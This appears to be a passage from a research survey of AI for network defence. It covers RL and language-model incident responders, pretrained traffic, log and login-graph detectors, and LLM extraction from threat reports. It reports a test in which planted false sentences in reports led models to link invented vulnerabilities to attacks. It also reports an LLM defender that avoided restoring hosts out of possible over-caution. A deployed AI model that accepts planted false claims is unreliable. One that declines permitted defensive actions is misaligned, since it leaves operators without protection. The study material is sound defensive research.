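In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested a related design on 37 virtual machines. They store the network as a database of facts, such as which user has an account on which host and where an alert suggests an attempted login. The policy processes these facts as a graph. It receives each asset's type but not its name, so two application servers look identical to it unless their connections or alerts differ. Nyberg and colleagues object to earlier designs that add up alerts over the whole network, because the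 total doesn't show where each alert occurred.

Randomly removing hosts from a group of three before each two-hour episode made no significant difference to any defender's score. That is encouraging but limited, since the group contained none of the machines targeted by one of the two attacker configurations. False alerts were a bigger problem. When simulated users were working, the learned policies' penalties against that attacker rose by 80% for a version trained with some false alerts and 109% for one trained without. A flexible representation keeps a policy usable when the network changes, but it does not help the policy distinguish false alerts from real ones.

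### Which form helps a model predict the network?

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what will happen next, so that a policy can practise on predicted intrusions instead of simulated ones. *CyberWorld* (Masukawa, Yun and colleagues, 2026) trained one such model with the same information in five forms, using a 15-host Cyberwheel network where the defender deploys and removes decoys. The vector form has five bits per host, which record whether the host is present, is a decoy, is isolated, is raising an alert now, or has ever raised one. One encoder with shared weights handles every host, so this form avoids the problem of fixed positions in the input and is closer to a set of entities than to a single vector.

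The table gives the average number of simulator steps before each defender first beat a simple rule that deploys decoys and then stops. Two attackers choose targets by following the network's connections. Most results come from three training runs, but four of the results for text and the combined form come from only two runs.

| Form | Taking down servers | Taking down servers, following connections | Stealing data | Stealing data, following connections |
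|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | 3,633 | 4,933 | 3,900 | 31,650 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Graph | 3,600 | 5,525 (2 of 3) | 4,600 | 15,750 |
| Vector and graph | 4,183 | 6,433 | 5,533 | 22,325 (2 of 3) |
| Text, processed by a frozen language model | 5,283 | 4,900 (2 of 3) | 4,000 | 7,850 |
| Vector and text, also trained to redraw the network as an image | 4,600 | 10,100 (1 of 3) | 5,525 | 12,200 (1 of 2) |

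Ordinary PPO needed 2.3 to 3.1 million steps when it succeeded against the first three attackers, and it never beat the rule against the fourth. The world model therefore mattered much more than the form of its input. The forms differed clearly only against the fourth attacker, where the graph and the text worked in every run and the vector did not.

Beating the rule once is a weak test, though. Against the fourth attacker, all five forms had median scores between 0 and −8 late in training, no better than the 0 scored by a defender that does nothing, so none had learned a lasting defence. The graph alone did not guarantee stability either. When Masukawa and colleagues trained a policy on the same graph without a world model, it often beat the rule early but then kept exceeding the limit on decoys, with a penalty of 5,000 points each time.

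They also trained new defenders on larger networks. Against the fourth attacker, the graph version beat the rule in one of three runs at 50 hosts and in one of three at 100. The vector version did not beat it in any run. At 100 hosts, the graph version needed 43 GB of memory and the vector version needed 10 GB. These runs show how training scales, but not whether a policy trained on 15 hosts could defend 100.

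### Describing the network in text

Language models need the state in words, or at least in labelled fields. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Cárdenas and colleagues describe a wrapper they built for CAGE 4 that translates each observation into six fields: the agent's name, the mission phase, its last action, whether that action succeeded or is still running, the messages from other defenders, and a list of suspicious activity. Fixed instructions explain the task, the actions and the answer format. The model returns an action with a reason, and if the code cannot parse the answer, the agent sleeps for that step.

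CAGE 4 lets defenders send eight bits per step but leaves their meaning open, so Castro and colleagues defined one. Suppose agent 3 sends 01000101, with bit 0 on the left:

| Bits | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Agent 3 has detected nothing malicious coming from agent 0's network |
| 1 | 1 | It has detected malicious activity coming from agent 1's network |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0, 0, 0 | Nothing malicious from the networks of agents 2, 3 or 4 |
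| 5 and 6 | 10 | An attacker has user-level access to a host in agent 3's own network |
| 7 | 1 | Agent 3 is busy with an action |

Bits 5 and 6 can also be 00 for no compromise, 01 for a scan or remote exploit, or 11 for administrator access. The message does not identify the host, and the defender of the three headquarters zones has to report one level for all three.

The models sometimes misread these messages. Castro and colleagues saw several cases in which a model attributed agent 3's message to agent 4, and they also report misread compromise levels. They do not give a cause, but the layout may have contributed. The messages do not name their senders, and the simulator's vector lists the four messages in order of agent number, leaving out the receiver. In the experiment whose reasoning they analysed, the language model was agent 4. If the text kept the same order, agent 3's message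 would have been fourth, and a model counting from one would have attributed it to agent 4. Labelling each message with its sender and writing the level in words would remove both sources of confusion.

The model also misread an action name, taking "Remove" to mean disconnecting the host until the prompt defined it as killing malicious processes. Definitions can also make a model too cautious. The model avoided restoring hosts, possibly because the prompt explained that restoring a host or blocking traffic disrupts users. The prompt also left out the option to sleep, so the model had no suitable choice while an earlier action was still running. In 93 of the 499 decisions analysed, the model treated earlier actions as failed and often ordered an analysis to find out why.

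The teams of only language models scored much worse than KEEP, but the wording of the input may explain part of that gap. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Castro and colleagues did not count how often each error occurred, so their error rates can't be compared with those of newer models.

### How much alert history to keep

Castro's wrapper sends only the current step, which keeps the input short but discards earlier alerts. This is a problem in CAGE 4, where each alert appears only once, so Singh and colleagues gave their defender a memory of unresolved alerts. CAGE 4 also includes code, described in CAGE Challenge's *Wrappers*, that tracks past observations and infers a readable table of the network's likely state.

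Keeping everything soon becomes impractical. If a host takes 20 tokens to describe, 1,010 hosts take about 20,000 tokens at every step, and a full record of 100 steps takes two million. Designers therefore condense the history in one of several ways:

- **A permanent flag.** CyberWorld's "alert ever" bit never forgets a host, but a false alert from the first minute looks the same as ten real ones.
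- **A decaying score.** Each step multiplies the old score by a factor below 1 and adds any new alert. With a factor of 0.9, an alert fades to 0.35 after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty, so an intruder who triggers one alert every fifty steps leaves almost no trace.
- **A running estimate.** The design in *DeepStage* (2026) merges logs and alerts into a graph, estimates the probability that the intrusion has reached each stage, and feeds both into a recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size summary at every step. The summary plays the role of the defender's belief, but a person cannot easily check what it has dropped.

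*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) is the closest test with a language model. It describes the network to the model in text. For each host, the text gives the current alert, a decayed alert history, any isolation or decoy in place, and an estimated attack stage from 0 to 6. For each subnet, it gives the alert totals and trend. A single frozen model picks a subnet every five steps and an action within that subnet at every step.

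With this input, Llama-3.3-70B limited the attacker's successful disruptions to at most 0.1% of steps on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts. Trendyol-70B, a cybersecurity model of the same size, did just as well on 15 hosts but let the attacker succeed on 11.6% of steps with 1,010 hosts. A condensed description can therefore work on a large network, but not with every model. Each result covers 20 episodes with one random seed. Doppalapudi and colleagues did not vary the amount of history, so their results cannot show how much history a model needs or how long the history can get before the model starts to miss alerts.

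## Can a model be pretrained on traffic, logs and network graphs?

The language models in the previous section received descriptions of the network written by ordinary code. A model can also learn from the telemetry itself. Packets, log entries and logins come in sequences, so a training program can hide some items and have the model predict them, as it would with words in a text. This suits defenders because it needs no labels, and they have huge amounts of unlabelled telemetry but few recorded attacks.

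| Telemetry | A token is | The model predicts | Adapting it to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | A few bytes of a packet, or one header field | Hidden bytes or fields | Train a classifier on the model's output, using labelled traffic |
| Logs | One log entry without its variable parts | A hidden entry, or the next one | Flag sequences whose real entries the model rated unlikely |
| Login graph | One computer, or one property of a connection | A hidden stop on a path through the network | Flag connections the model rated unlikely |

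The log and graph detectors can learn from normal activity, without examples of attacks. But they flag anything unusual, including a new employee's first login.

### How netFound learns from packets

A packet has headers, which hold delivery information, and a payload, which holds the content. A flow is the series of packets in one connection. Encryption hides most payloads, so an observer on the network sees the headers and part of the opening handshake.

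Early traffic models treated packets as if they were text or images. ET-BERT, which many later models build on, applies the method of the language model BERT to overlapping pairs of bytes. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* that the overlap lets the model fill in a hidden token by copying from its neighbours. Four bytes a, b, c and d become the tokens ab, bc and cd. If bc is hidden, the model can copy b from the first token and c from the last, so it learns little about traffic. YaTC treats a flow as an image and hides whole patches of it. Its predictions collapse towards average byte values, which are meaningless in a header. For example, the protocol number is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP, and an average of the two identifies neither.

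*netFound* (Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues, 2023, since heavily revised) uses one token per packet header field. It leaves out payloads and IP addresses, partly for privacy and partly so that the model cannot memorise them. Each token also includes the packet's timing and direction and the size of its burst, a group of packets sent close together. The model applies attention within each burst, then across summaries of the bursts. It takes at most 12 bursts of six packets, so it misses whatever an intruder does later in a long connection.

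Pretraining combines four tasks:

- restore the tokens that the training program has hidden, 30% of the total
- detect whether a burst from another flow has replaced one of the originals
- predict a burst's timing, packet count and size in bytes
- predict whether a burst is incoming or outgoing

Beltiukov and colleagues pretrain the model on about four billion flows from several weeks of traffic at a US university. To adapt the model, they add a small classifier and train it on labelled flows, either keeping the pretrained model frozen or fine-tuning all of it. Testing with the frozen model shows more clearly what pretraining contributed.

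The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. The last row instead gives how often the right app was among the model's top ten guesses.

| Task | netFound, frozen | Best rival, frozen | netFound, fine-tuned | Best rival, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the application (20 classes) | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
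| Name the kind of VPN traffic (17 classes) | 0.810 | 0.668 | 0.900 | 0.936 |
| Name the attack, if any (8 classes) | 0.994 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Name the mobile app (210 classes) | 0.456 | 0.232 | 0.654 | 0.870 |

These results are for the largest netFound model, which has 663 million parameters. It has a clear lead on two of the frozen tests. After fine-tuning, rivals are ahead on three of the four tasks here, although Beltiukov and colleagues, who reported these results, call netFound the top performer. They note that some rivals had pretrained on the test datasets. That does not explain the largest gap, because Pcap-Encoder, the rival that scored 0.870 on mobile apps, had not pretrained on that dataset. The researchers did not retrain netFound with individual parts removed, so it is unclear which of its design choices help.

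A separate test measured detection of attacks using Heartbleed, a software flaw that lets attackers read a server's memory. ET-BERT, YaTC and Pcap-Encoder all detected them with F1 scores above 0.99 in a standard intrusion dataset. Beltiukov and colleagues then repaired a known fault in the dataset by splitting the recorded connection after each attack. The three models' scores fell to almost zero because they had learned a quirk of the recording, while netFound's stayed at 0.9998.

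### Flawed tests on encrypted traffic

Similar faults affect much of the work on encrypted traffic, where models are trained to identify the application or website behind a connection. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) traced many of the high scores to how researchers split their data into training and test sets.

TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, numbers the bytes in each connection from a random starting point, so packets from the same connection have similar sequence numbers. If researchers split packets at random into training and test sets, most test packets come from connections that also appear in the training set. A model can then copy the label of a training packet with a similar sequence number, which doesn't work in real use because every connection is new. Researchers can avoid this problem by splitting the data by flow, which keeps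 all packets of a connection in the same set.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two splits on a dataset of visits to 120 websites. The table gives the model's accuracy at identifying the website from one packet.

| Model | Split by packet, fine-tuned | Split by flow, fine-tuned | Split by flow, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% | 10.9% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% | 15.5% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% | 8.8% |
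| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% | 29.7% |
| netFound (earlier version) | 71.0% | 39.9% | 1.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because Zhao and colleagues also gave every website the same number of training examples in the flow split, which left less data for the common ones. In a cleaner experiment, they kept the packet split and removed only the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps, and ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 52.2%. They also replaced ET-BERT's pretrained weights with random ones before fine-tuning, and it still reached 97.1%, so pretraining had contributed almost nothing.

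The test was unfair to netFound, which takes a whole flow as input but was given the same packet 72 times. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models whole flows, a fine-tuned netFound identified websites most accurately, at 90.8%, but its accuracy was only 28.0% when its pretrained weights were frozen.

Zhao and colleagues pretrained their own model, Pcap-Encoder, to answer questions about packet headers. It held up best of the pretrained models, but three standard tree-based classifiers did better using header fields selected by experts. They had F1 scores of 78 to 82 on the 120 websites, against 64 for the frozen Pcap-Encoder. All four models depended on IP addresses, which often reveal the website. Without the addresses, the tree-based classifiers scored about 40 and Pcap-Encoder 13.

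Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found that 98.9% of the sessions in the most popular "encrypted" dataset, ISCXVPN2016, were not encrypted. In a dataset of traffic from Tor, an anonymity network, the figure was 89.3%. They then tested ET-BERT and YaTC on two datasets of properly encrypted traffic, using ten websites from each. Randomising the addresses, sequence numbers and other shortcut fields lowered ET-BERT's average accuracy across the two datasets from 0.91 to 0.59 and YaTC's from 0.93 to 0.68.

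Given only encrypted payloads, ET-BERT scored between 0.09 and 0.14, about the 0.10 expected from guessing. YaTC scored roughly 0.3, but it scored about the same when Wickramasinghe and colleagues replaced the payload with random bytes, because it was using the payload's length. These results are evidence against some designers' assumption that encrypted payloads contain faint patterns a model could learn.

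Even without leakage, the output of a pretrained model can be hard to use. In *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025) measured how similar four models' output vectors were for unrelated flows. The average similarity was 0.86, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Vectors this similar make it hard for a classifier to tell flows apart. Correcting this without changing the models' architecture raised F1 by up to 0.35.

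### What pretraining still adds after the corrections

Liu and colleagues replied to these criticisms in November 2026. They split the data by flow, hid the addresses and ports, and measured how well one byte predicts another. Encrypted bytes predicted almost nothing. The unencrypted parts, such as the server's side of the handshake, contained patterns, which were strongest between adjacent bytes.

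They confirmed this by scrambling payloads in the first five packets of each website visit. Scrambling the last four packets lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 89.0%, while scrambling only the first packet, which contains the server's handshake, lowered it to 61.1%.

They built a model, AlignTraffic, around this finding. It pairs a network that restores single hidden bytes with one that predicts the next byte, and trains them to produce matching outputs for the same traffic. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the best of three simple classifiers. The scores are macro-F1, the unweighted average of F1 over all classes, in percent.

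| Task | AlignTraffic | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Website, from five packets | 89.2 | 58.5 |
| Application, from five packets | 83.9 | 69.1 |
| Application, from one packet | 74.3 | 68.4 |
| Application behind a VPN, from one packet | 83.4 | 59.4 |
| Website, from one packet | 25.0 | 63.7 |
| Application behind Tor, from one packet | 25.8 | 3.2 |

Pretraining can therefore help in a fair test, provided the input includes unencrypted data that the model can learn from. A single packet from the middle of a website visit rarely contains any. AlignTraffic is also slower than ET-BERT, taking 63 milliseconds per inference compared with 18.

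All these tasks involve identifying software or websites, which is quite different from detecting an intruder. The usual test for malicious traffic is too easy to show which models are better. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, all six frozen models separated malware from normal traffic with at least 97.6% accuracy, including those that could barely recognise a website.

### Predicting the next log entry

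Log models usually begin by replacing the variable parts of each entry with a placeholder. "Accepted password for alice from 10.0.0.5" becomes "Accepted password for * from *", a template known as a log key. The log is then a sequence of keys from a limited vocabulary, much as a sentence is a sequence of words.

LogBERT is a typical example. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), it trains only on normal logs, learning to predict hidden log keys and to place its summaries of normal sequences close together. At detection time, it hides random keys in a new sequence and lists the *k* most likely candidates for each. If the real key is not on the list, the entry counts as anomalous.

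Suppose a server's normal sequence is "connection opened", "password accepted", "session started", "session closed". An intruder guessing passwords adds a run of "password rejected" entries, which were rare in that position in the training data. But a model that hides a random third of the entries and predicts only those will miss a single odd entry two times in three. LogGPT avoids this by predicting each next entry from the earlier ones. It is then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, using a reward that depends on whether the real entry is among the top *k* predictions.

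Neither method helps much against an intruder with a stolen password. The intruder's login produces the same sequence of log keys as the owner's, because the user name and address that would reveal the difference are among the parts removed.

The published scores are also weak evidence that a model can detect intrusions. Many of the detectors listed in *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models for log analysis, report F1 on the same two datasets, HDFS, from a distributed file system, and BGL, from a supercomputer. The labelled anomalies in both are malfunctions rather than attacks.

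### Base rates and false alarms

Intrusions are so rare that even an accurate detector is hard to use. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, ten of them malicious. A detector that finds 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and only about ten true ones.

- It catches 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 malicious events.
- It wrongly flags 0.001 × 999,990, or about 1,000, harmless ones.

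Only about 1% of the alerts are real. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 168 hours to check one day's alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless event in 100,000, a hundred times fewer than it does now.

Accuracy hides the problem. This detector is right about 99.9% of events, but a detector that never raises an alert is right about 99.999%.

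A common alternative is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious event gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It can also mislead. Suppose a detector ranks all million events by suspicion and puts 1,000 harmless ones first, then the ten malicious ones. Its AUC is 0.999, because each malicious event outranks 99.9% of the harmless ones. But an analyst working down the list would have to check 1,000 harmless events before reaching a malicious one.

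Average precision reflects how many benign events an analyst has to read through in a ranking to find the malicious ones. At the position of each malicious event, it takes the share of events up to that point that are malicious, and then averages these shares. In the example the shares run from 1/1,001 to 10/1,010, so the average precision is about 0.005. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of malicious events in the data, here 0.00001.

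### CyberGFM: finding lateral movement in logins

An intruder moving from machine to machine often makes connections that nobody normally makes, such as a laptop in the personnel department logging in to the server that controls all accounts. *CyberGFM* (King, Trindade and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes all three KEEP authors, pretrains a small BERT model to detect such connections. It treats the network as a graph in which computers are nodes and logins or traffic flows are links.

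1. A program takes random walks through the graph. It starts at one computer, follows a random link to the next, and continues. The walks serve as sentences.
2. Each computer's identifier becomes a token, and so does each property of a link, such as its protocol or packet count. Numbers above 100 are rounded up to a power of ten, so 1,123 packets become 10⁴.
3. The program hides part of each walk and the model fills it in. The share of hidden tokens starts at 70% and falls to 15%.
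4. For fine-tuning, the program hides only the last computer in the walk, so the task matches detection. If the links have no recorded properties, the model instead learns to tell real links from randomly invented ones.

To score a new connection, the model takes a walk that ends at the source computer and estimates how likely the connection's properties and destination are. A low probability means the connection is suspicious.

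King and colleagues tested CyberGFM on three datasets. OpTC has 976 computers and three staged attacks, UNSW-NB15 has 50 computers under constant attack, and LANL has logins from about 15,600 computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The test sets contained a tenth of the normal links and all the malicious ones. The random-ranking row is estimated from those proportions.

| Detector | OpTC, average precision | UNSW-NB15, average precision | LANL, average precision | LANL, AUC |
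|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.007 | about 0.65 | 0.0015 | 0.5 |
| N2V (random walks, older language method) | 0.352 | 0.681 | 0.061 | 0.950 |
| Pikachu (random walks in time order) | 0.388 | 0.919 | 0.143 | 0.971 |
| Euler (graph neural network) | 0.642 | 0.792 | 0.063 | 0.972 |
| Argus (graph neural network) | 0.785 | 0.918 | 0.228 | 0.982 |
| CyberGFM | 0.898 | 0.987 | 0.760 | 0.999 |

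The choice of measure matters on LANL, where all five detectors have an AUC of at least 0.95 but their average precision ranges from 0.06 to 0.76. The UNSW-NB15 scores are less impressive than they look because about two-thirds of the test links are malicious.

Pretraining improved average precision on all three datasets, though only slightly on the two smaller ones. Without it, the model overfitted on LANL and its test score fell during fine-tuning. A version that followed logins only in time order did worse on LANL, at 0.570, possibly because its walks were often only half as long.

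The LANL score would not carry over unchanged to a working network. About one test link in 680 was malicious. If CyberGFM raised one false alarm for each correct alarm on that test, the same settings would produce nearly 150 false alarms for each correct one on a network where only one link in 100,000 was malicious.

A second concern is that King and colleagues split the normal links at random, while many earlier studies trained only on data from before the attack. They could not do the same because UNSW-NB15 is under attack from the start and many LANL computers first appear during or after the attack. The random split lets the model train on normal activity from the test period, so the test links probably look more familiar than links from a future day would. All five detectors used the same split, so the comparison between them is fair, but their scores are probably too high.

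CyberGFM treats each computer's identifier as a token, so it also cannot score a computer that was absent from its training data, and a model trained at one company is useless at another. It uses the training method of foundation models but lacks their breadth, with 2.6 million parameters and training data from a single network. *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model* (Larroche, 2025) comes closer to the usual meaning of a foundation model. Larroche, of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, built a detector from an existing graph model without training it on any security data. It matched the best detectors of the time, but King and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

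## How are threat reports turned into knowledge a defence system can use?

Threat intelligence consists of reports and data on attackers, their tools, their methods and the traces they leave. Security companies, government agencies and researchers publish most reports as prose for human readers, but a detection tool or a trained policy needs identifiers, links and conditions in a fixed form. Foundation models do this conversion in Li and Zhu's design, but analysts currently do much of it by hand. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which Microsoft's threat analysts said that working through the incident in one article usually takes several hours.

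### One short report, step by step

The following report, including its groups and product, is invented. CVE-A and CVE-B stand for entries in CVE, the public list of known software vulnerabilities.

> In March, Grey Heron broke into two hospitals through CVE-A, a flaw in the FileGate file-transfer server that lets anyone upload a script and run it. The intruders stole passwords from the server's memory and used Remote Desktop to reach a backup server. Their software sent data to 203.0.113.25. FileGate's maker has since fixed CVE-A. Last year it fixed CVE-B, which another group, Ash Finch, had used against banks.

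| Step | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Extract entities | Group: Grey Heron. Product: FileGate. Vulnerability: CVE-A. Address: 203.0.113.25 |
| Extract relations | Grey Heron exploited CVE-A. CVE-A affects FileGate. Grey Heron used 203.0.113.25 |
| Map behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK | T1190 (exploiting a public-facing application), T1003 (dumping credentials), T1021.001 (Remote Desktop) |
| Link the vulnerability to a weakness | CVE-A is a case of CWE-434, unrestricted upload of a dangerous type of file |
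| Merge into a knowledge graph | Add the new links to the existing entry for Grey Heron, which another company's reports call Team 12 |
| Write a detection rule | Raise an alert when the FileGate service starts a command shell |

CWE is a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, so each relation in the second row becomes one link. Some steps take judgement. For example, a script that intruders upload to a server and run there also fits ATT&CK's entry for web shells, T1505.003, so two careful analysts could produce different lists.

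Suppose the model also wrongly links Grey Heron to CVE-B. Checking that the identifier occurs in the report will not catch the error, because CVE-B does occur there. The next step looks up the weakness behind CVE-B, say SQL injection, and adds it to Grey Heron's methods. In the graph, Grey Heron and Ash Finch now share a vulnerability, which an analyst might take as a sign that the groups are connected. The last step produces a rule against SQL injection, which will not fire when Grey Heron uploads its script. Anyone who later checks why the rule exists will find that the vulnerability, weakness and method are consistent, because all three come from the same wrong link.

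Small error rates also compound. If each of the six steps were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, only about 53% of facts would come through without an error.

### Extraction from full-length reports

Early published results for language models looked good partly because the inputs were short. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) found that several precision figures of 0.83 to 0.89 came from inputs of 18 to 106 words. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct.

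GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 were tested on 350 real reports averaging 3,009 words. Each report describes one campaign by one of 86 hacking groups. The models had to extract the group, the campaign's start date, the vulnerabilities it exploited and its method of entry. For the method of entry, the models chose from a fixed list. The table shows the range of results across the three models.

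| Item | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.68–0.80 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.58–0.61 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.70–0.71 |
| Method of entry | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.67–0.87 |

About three in ten of the vulnerabilities the models gave were wrong, and they missed at least one in ten of the correct ones. Fine-tuning helped only with the method of entry, where Gemini's F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.87.

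Mezzi and colleagues also ran each prompt ten times with the most deterministic settings available, to test consistency. The scores varied, with confidence intervals up to 0.02 wide for extraction. They treat this as a serious problem, but the variation is small compared with the errors. The intervals describe averages over many reports, so they can't show how often the answer for a particular report changed.

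The third test measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is perfect. For vulnerabilities, GPT-4o's error was 0.28, the same as that of a model that is 95% confident in answers that are right 67% of the time. A pipeline that accepts every answer above a confidence threshold would let many wrong ones through. Fine-tuning lowered the error for vulnerabilities to 0.18 but almost doubled it for campaigns, from 0.25 to 0.48.

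*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) repeated the exercise on the same collection with newer models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash found 81% to 98% of the right items in the test reports, but their precision was 0.28 to 0.34 for groups and 0.06 to 0.07 for vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15 vulnerabilities per report where the reference answer had at most two. The larger GPT-6.1-Sol did no better on vulnerabilities, with a precision of 0.057. The low precision is not evidence that models have got worse since 2025, because Qian counted every extracted string as a prediction, while Mezzi and colleagues used a narrower rule.

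Qian's analysis of the errors is more useful than the scores. Two language models labelled a sample of 360 extracted items, and Qian weighted the results to represent the full output:

| Extracted item | Share |
|---|---|
| In the report, but as background to the incident | 65.6% |
| Part of the incident, but missing from the reference answer | 19.9% |
| Correct | 10.0% |
| Not supported by the report at all | 1.2% |
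| Other | 3.3% |

The most common error is therefore the one in the Grey Heron example, a real identifier that belongs to a different attack. Hallucination is output that looks plausible but is false or unrelated to the case. It was rare in the narrow sense of invented names. Nearly a fifth of the items may not be errors, because the reference answers list only the main entities. Qian presents these shares as a breakdown of the errors, but they add up to 100% only if the correct items are included. No human has checked the labels yet.

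The models' stated confidence was of little use, because more than 97% of their ratings fell between 80 and 100. Qian got better results by running each extraction five more times and ranking the items by how often they reappeared. For vulnerabilities, the top 20% of this ranking contained 96% of the correct items, so a reviewer could skip most of the list. For groups, however, 11 of the first 13 items were wrong.

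An item that a model extracts in every run may still be false. Qian added one false sentence to each of 45 reports, linking an invented vulnerability to the attack. The two cheaper models accepted the invented vulnerability in 96% and 100% of cases, and it appeared in repeated runs about as often as the real one. Even when the sentence said the vulnerability was unrelated to the case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash linked it to the attack in 27% of reports and GLM-5.3-Flash in 4.5%. Attackers could exploit this weakness by planting false reports.

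### Mapping behaviour to techniques and weaknesses

Addresses and file hashes have a recognisable form, but a report may describe an attack technique without naming it. Chen and colleagues tested models on extracting both, using work by Microsoft's analysts that included 1,310 indicators (traces such as addresses and hashes) and 1,565 technique labels. GPT-4o, o3-mini and a fine-tuned GPT-4o extracted indicators with a precision of 0.82 to 0.88. For ATT&CK techniques, their precision was 0.24 to 0.35 and their recall 0.18 to 0.23. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on Microsoft's security data lowered its precision on techniques from 0.28 to 0.24.

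Chen and colleagues give an example of each kind of error. One model reported the identifier of a software revision as the hash of a malicious file. Another paired the technique number T1556.004 with the name "Bypass User Account Control", although that number belongs to an entry on network device authentication. A program can catch the second error by looking up the number in ATT&CK. Somebody has to check the context to catch the first, because a revision identifier and a file hash can have the same format.

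CTIBench (2024) is the usual public test of these skills. According to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), its tasks include linking vulnerabilities to weaknesses, predicting how severe a vulnerability is, extracting techniques and naming the group behind an attack. It also has 2,500 multiple-choice questions. AthenaBench (2025) draws its questions from live sources such as ATT&CK. It adds the task of recommending mitigations for an attack scenario, though a language model wrote most of the scenarios, with human review. *AttackSeqBench* (2025) tests whether models understand the order of steps in an attack, which earlier benchmarks don't test. Defenders need to know that order to guess what an intruder will do next.

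Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight security benchmarks, first with each benchmark's own code and then with one common procedure for prompts, answer extraction and scoring. The common procedure moved nine of the ten models by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Several causes had nothing to do with security knowledge:

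- CTIBench's code ignored answers that it could not read. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 weakness questions, both correct, so its score was 100%. Under the common procedure, it was 70.9%.
- CTIBench has two rules for naming the attacker, one of which gives credit for a related group. Llama-3.3-70B scored 44% under the strict rule and 70% under the lenient one.
- Some reference answers are wrong. Berriche and colleagues had an automated checker look up 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer, and it found 238 mistakes in the official answers.

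CTIBench and AthenaBench both test whether a model can name the group behind an attack, but the ten models ranked quite differently on the two benchmarks. Under the common procedure, the best model named the right group in only 42% of AthenaBench's cases. A defence system should therefore not base its response mainly on who the attacker appears to be.

### Merging the facts into a graph

A graph becomes more useful as it collects facts from many reports, but the program must recognise when two names mean the same thing. If it misses that Grey Heron and Team 12 are one group, it splits the evidence between two entries. If it wrongly merges two groups, it attributes the methods of one to the other. Among the 86 groups in Qian's reference data, 26 aliases belong to more than one group. In one check, accepting aliases as matches raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's measured precision on group names from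 0.39 to 0.57.

Hakim and Song (2026), in *Ranked by the Matcher*, built a pipeline called CTIForge to measure how much each step contributes. It works as follows:

1. The program splits the report into paragraphs and records where each one came from.
2. A language model extracts relations from each paragraph, along with the sentence that supports each one.
3. Fixed rules check every relation. They reject impossible pairs, such as an address that exploits a person, and swap the two ends of a relation if they are the wrong way round. They also flag relations that the quoted sentence supports only weakly.
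4. A table of known aliases merges names. The program also merges names that a text-similarity measure rates as very close, provided they are of the same type, so malware never merges with a company.
5. The program combines the graphs from all the reports and keeps the source of each link.

Using GPT-4o, CTIForge extracted relations from 149 reports with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.43. By this measure, nearly half the links in the graph are wrong and more than half of the correct ones are missing.

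However, the measure depends heavily on what counts as a match. If the model extracts "Grey Heron used Remote Desktop" and the reference answer is "Grey Heron moved through Remote Desktop Protocol", somebody has to decide whether they match. Hakim and Song scored one set of CTIForge's output under seven matching rules and got F1 values from 0.16 to 0.70. They also rescored ten published systems under eight rules, and 11 of the 45 pairwise rankings changed with the rule. Only five of the twelve publications they checked described a matching rule precisely enough to reproduce. No automatic rule agreed with human reviewers on more than 71% of cases, while a language model acting as judge agreed on 86%. Small differences between published F1 scores for graph building are therefore very weak evidence that one system is better than another.

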